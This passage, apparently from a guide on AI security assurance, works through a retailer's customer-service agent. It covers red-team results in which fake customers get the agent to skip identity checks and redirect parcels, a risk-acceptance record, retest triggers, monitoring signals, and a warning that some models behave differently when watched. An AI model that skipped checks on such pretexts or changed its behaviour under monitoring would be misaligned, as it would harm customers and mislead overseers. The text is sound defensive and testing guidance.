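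In April, testers made 400 adaptive attempts and succeeded three times, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 1.9%. The retailer expects 1,000 such attempts a year, and each redirected parcel costs it £80. The expected loss is therefore no more than about £1,550 a year if real fraudsters are no better than the testers. The record might look like this:

| Entry | What the retailer writes |
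|---|---|
| Remaining risk | A fraudster posing as a customer persuades the agent to redirect a parcel; expected loss up to £1,550 a year, against a limit of £2,000 |
| Evidence and its date | Adaptive test of 14 April 2026: three successes in 400 attempts |
| Configuration | The exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and filter |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service, who can pay for a fix or switch the agent off |
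| Expiry date | 14 October 2026 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A change to the configuration, a relevant new attack, or five redirected parcels in a month |
| Action on withdrawal | Staff handle all address changes until someone signs a new record |

Without the last entry, the acceptance could expire and the agent carry on as before because nobody had agreed what to do instead. The accountable person should also be able to refuse, which is hard for a junior engineer whose signature is needed for a launch on Friday.

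The retailer may need information from the model's developer to keep the record accurate. Under EN 304 223, developers that identify an AI security threat they can't resolve have to tell System Operators, so that the operators can include it in their own threat analysis. Operators then have to tell End-users. The standard requires this communication ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that it describe the risk, its possible effects and the recommended action. A developer could arguably conform by saying only that its model may be vulnerable to prompt injection. It would be more useful to tell operators that the new version is more likely to skip an identity check when a customer claims to be in a hurry. Telling customers about a threat doesn't mean they have agreed to bear any resulting loss.

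### When to test again

Changes to the system and new information about attackers can both make a test result obsolete:

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | Adaptive attacks on every serious goal, since the agent's responses may have changed |
| New tool or permission | Direct checks of the agent's access, then attacks that use the new tool |
| New data source | Hostile instructions placed in that source |
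| New attack technique | That technique, adapted to this system |
| An incident or near miss | The route the attacker used, variations on it, and the monitoring that should have caught it |
| Expiry of the acceptance | Everything the accountable person relied on |

EN 304 223 covers some of these triggers. It requires companies to repeat their threat analysis when they introduce or update a setting, and to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. But it only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, and that they help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering early access. The retailer would benefit from including notice of updates and early access in its contract.

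#### Signs that a control has weakened

Monitoring can catch unannounced changes. In 2025, NIST staff held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects. The report collects difficulties that practitioners described, so it is better evidence of what is missing than of which methods work.

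Participants wanted organisations to establish what normal performance looks like and to set "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review. For the retailer, useful signals might include:

- The filter usually flags about 110 emails a day, but this week it has flagged 40. Attackers may have lost interest, or they may have found wording that it misses. Sending it a few known hostile emails would help to distinguish the two.
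- The database is refusing more forbidden requests from the agent. The permission limit is working, but something earlier in the chain may have stopped working.
- Staff approve refunds in two seconds and haven't refused one for a month.
- The agent's log has fewer entries than the database has changes, so some actions are going unrecorded.

The last comparison can be difficult. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across different parts of a system. The model's supplier may hold one part of the record and the retailer another, so it helps to give each customer request a number that appears in both. The logs may also contain customers' private messages, so the retailer has to limit who can read them.

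Rao and colleagues also warn that some models seem to behave differently when someone is monitoring them. This is a reason to watch the parcels and the database as well as the agent's own account of its reasoning. Participants asked how often organisations should monitor and re-evaluate a system, whether "continuous" means continuous, and how monitoring differs from an audit. The report lists these as open questions. The retailer's staff could reasonably monitor the system to find problems quickly, while an assessor periodically checks whether the monitoring works and whether anyone responds to it.

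### A valid certificate and an outdated test

Suppose the retailer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid from February 2026 until February 2029. On 8 September, the model's supplier retires the version the retailer tested in April and moves the agent to a new one. The filter, instructions and permissions stay the same. The new version meets one of the conditions for withdrawal, so staff take over address changes that day.

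The testers repeat the April test, adapting their attacks to the new model, and 22 of 400 attempts succeed. At that 5.5% success rate, the expected loss is £4,400 a year, more than twice the limit. The new model may be better at most of its work, but it skips the identity check more often when given a plausible excuse.

The retailer's evidence now looks like this:

| Evidence | Status after the update |
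|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Valid, because the management process hasn't changed |
| Filter logs from April to September | Still good evidence that the filter was running |
| Direct checks of the database permissions | Repeated in an afternoon, with the same results |
| Adaptive test of 14 April | Out of date, because it describes a model the retailer no longer uses |

The certification body has no reason to withdraw the certificate. The retailer noticed the change, retested the agent and stopped relying on the old result, which is how a management system should work. If it had skipped the retest, the certificate would have remained valid, and an auditor might have noticed at the next yearly visit in February. A customer who saw only the certificate couldn't have known whether the retailer had retested the agent.

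Monitoring alone would probably have been slower than the retest. At the new success rate, fraudsters would redirect four or five parcels a month, so any given month would have only about an even chance of reaching the threshold of five. Customers would also need time to notice and report the missing parcels.

The head of customer service could raise the limit to £5,000 and sign a new record, but the retailer has a better option. It changes the order software so that nobody can redirect a parcel without entering a code sent to the phone number on the customer's account. Testers then bypass the model and send address changes to the software with missing, expired and incorrect codes, and the software refuses them all. The agent's other tasks will still need retesting after the next model update, but the identity check will no longer depend on how the model responds to an excuse.
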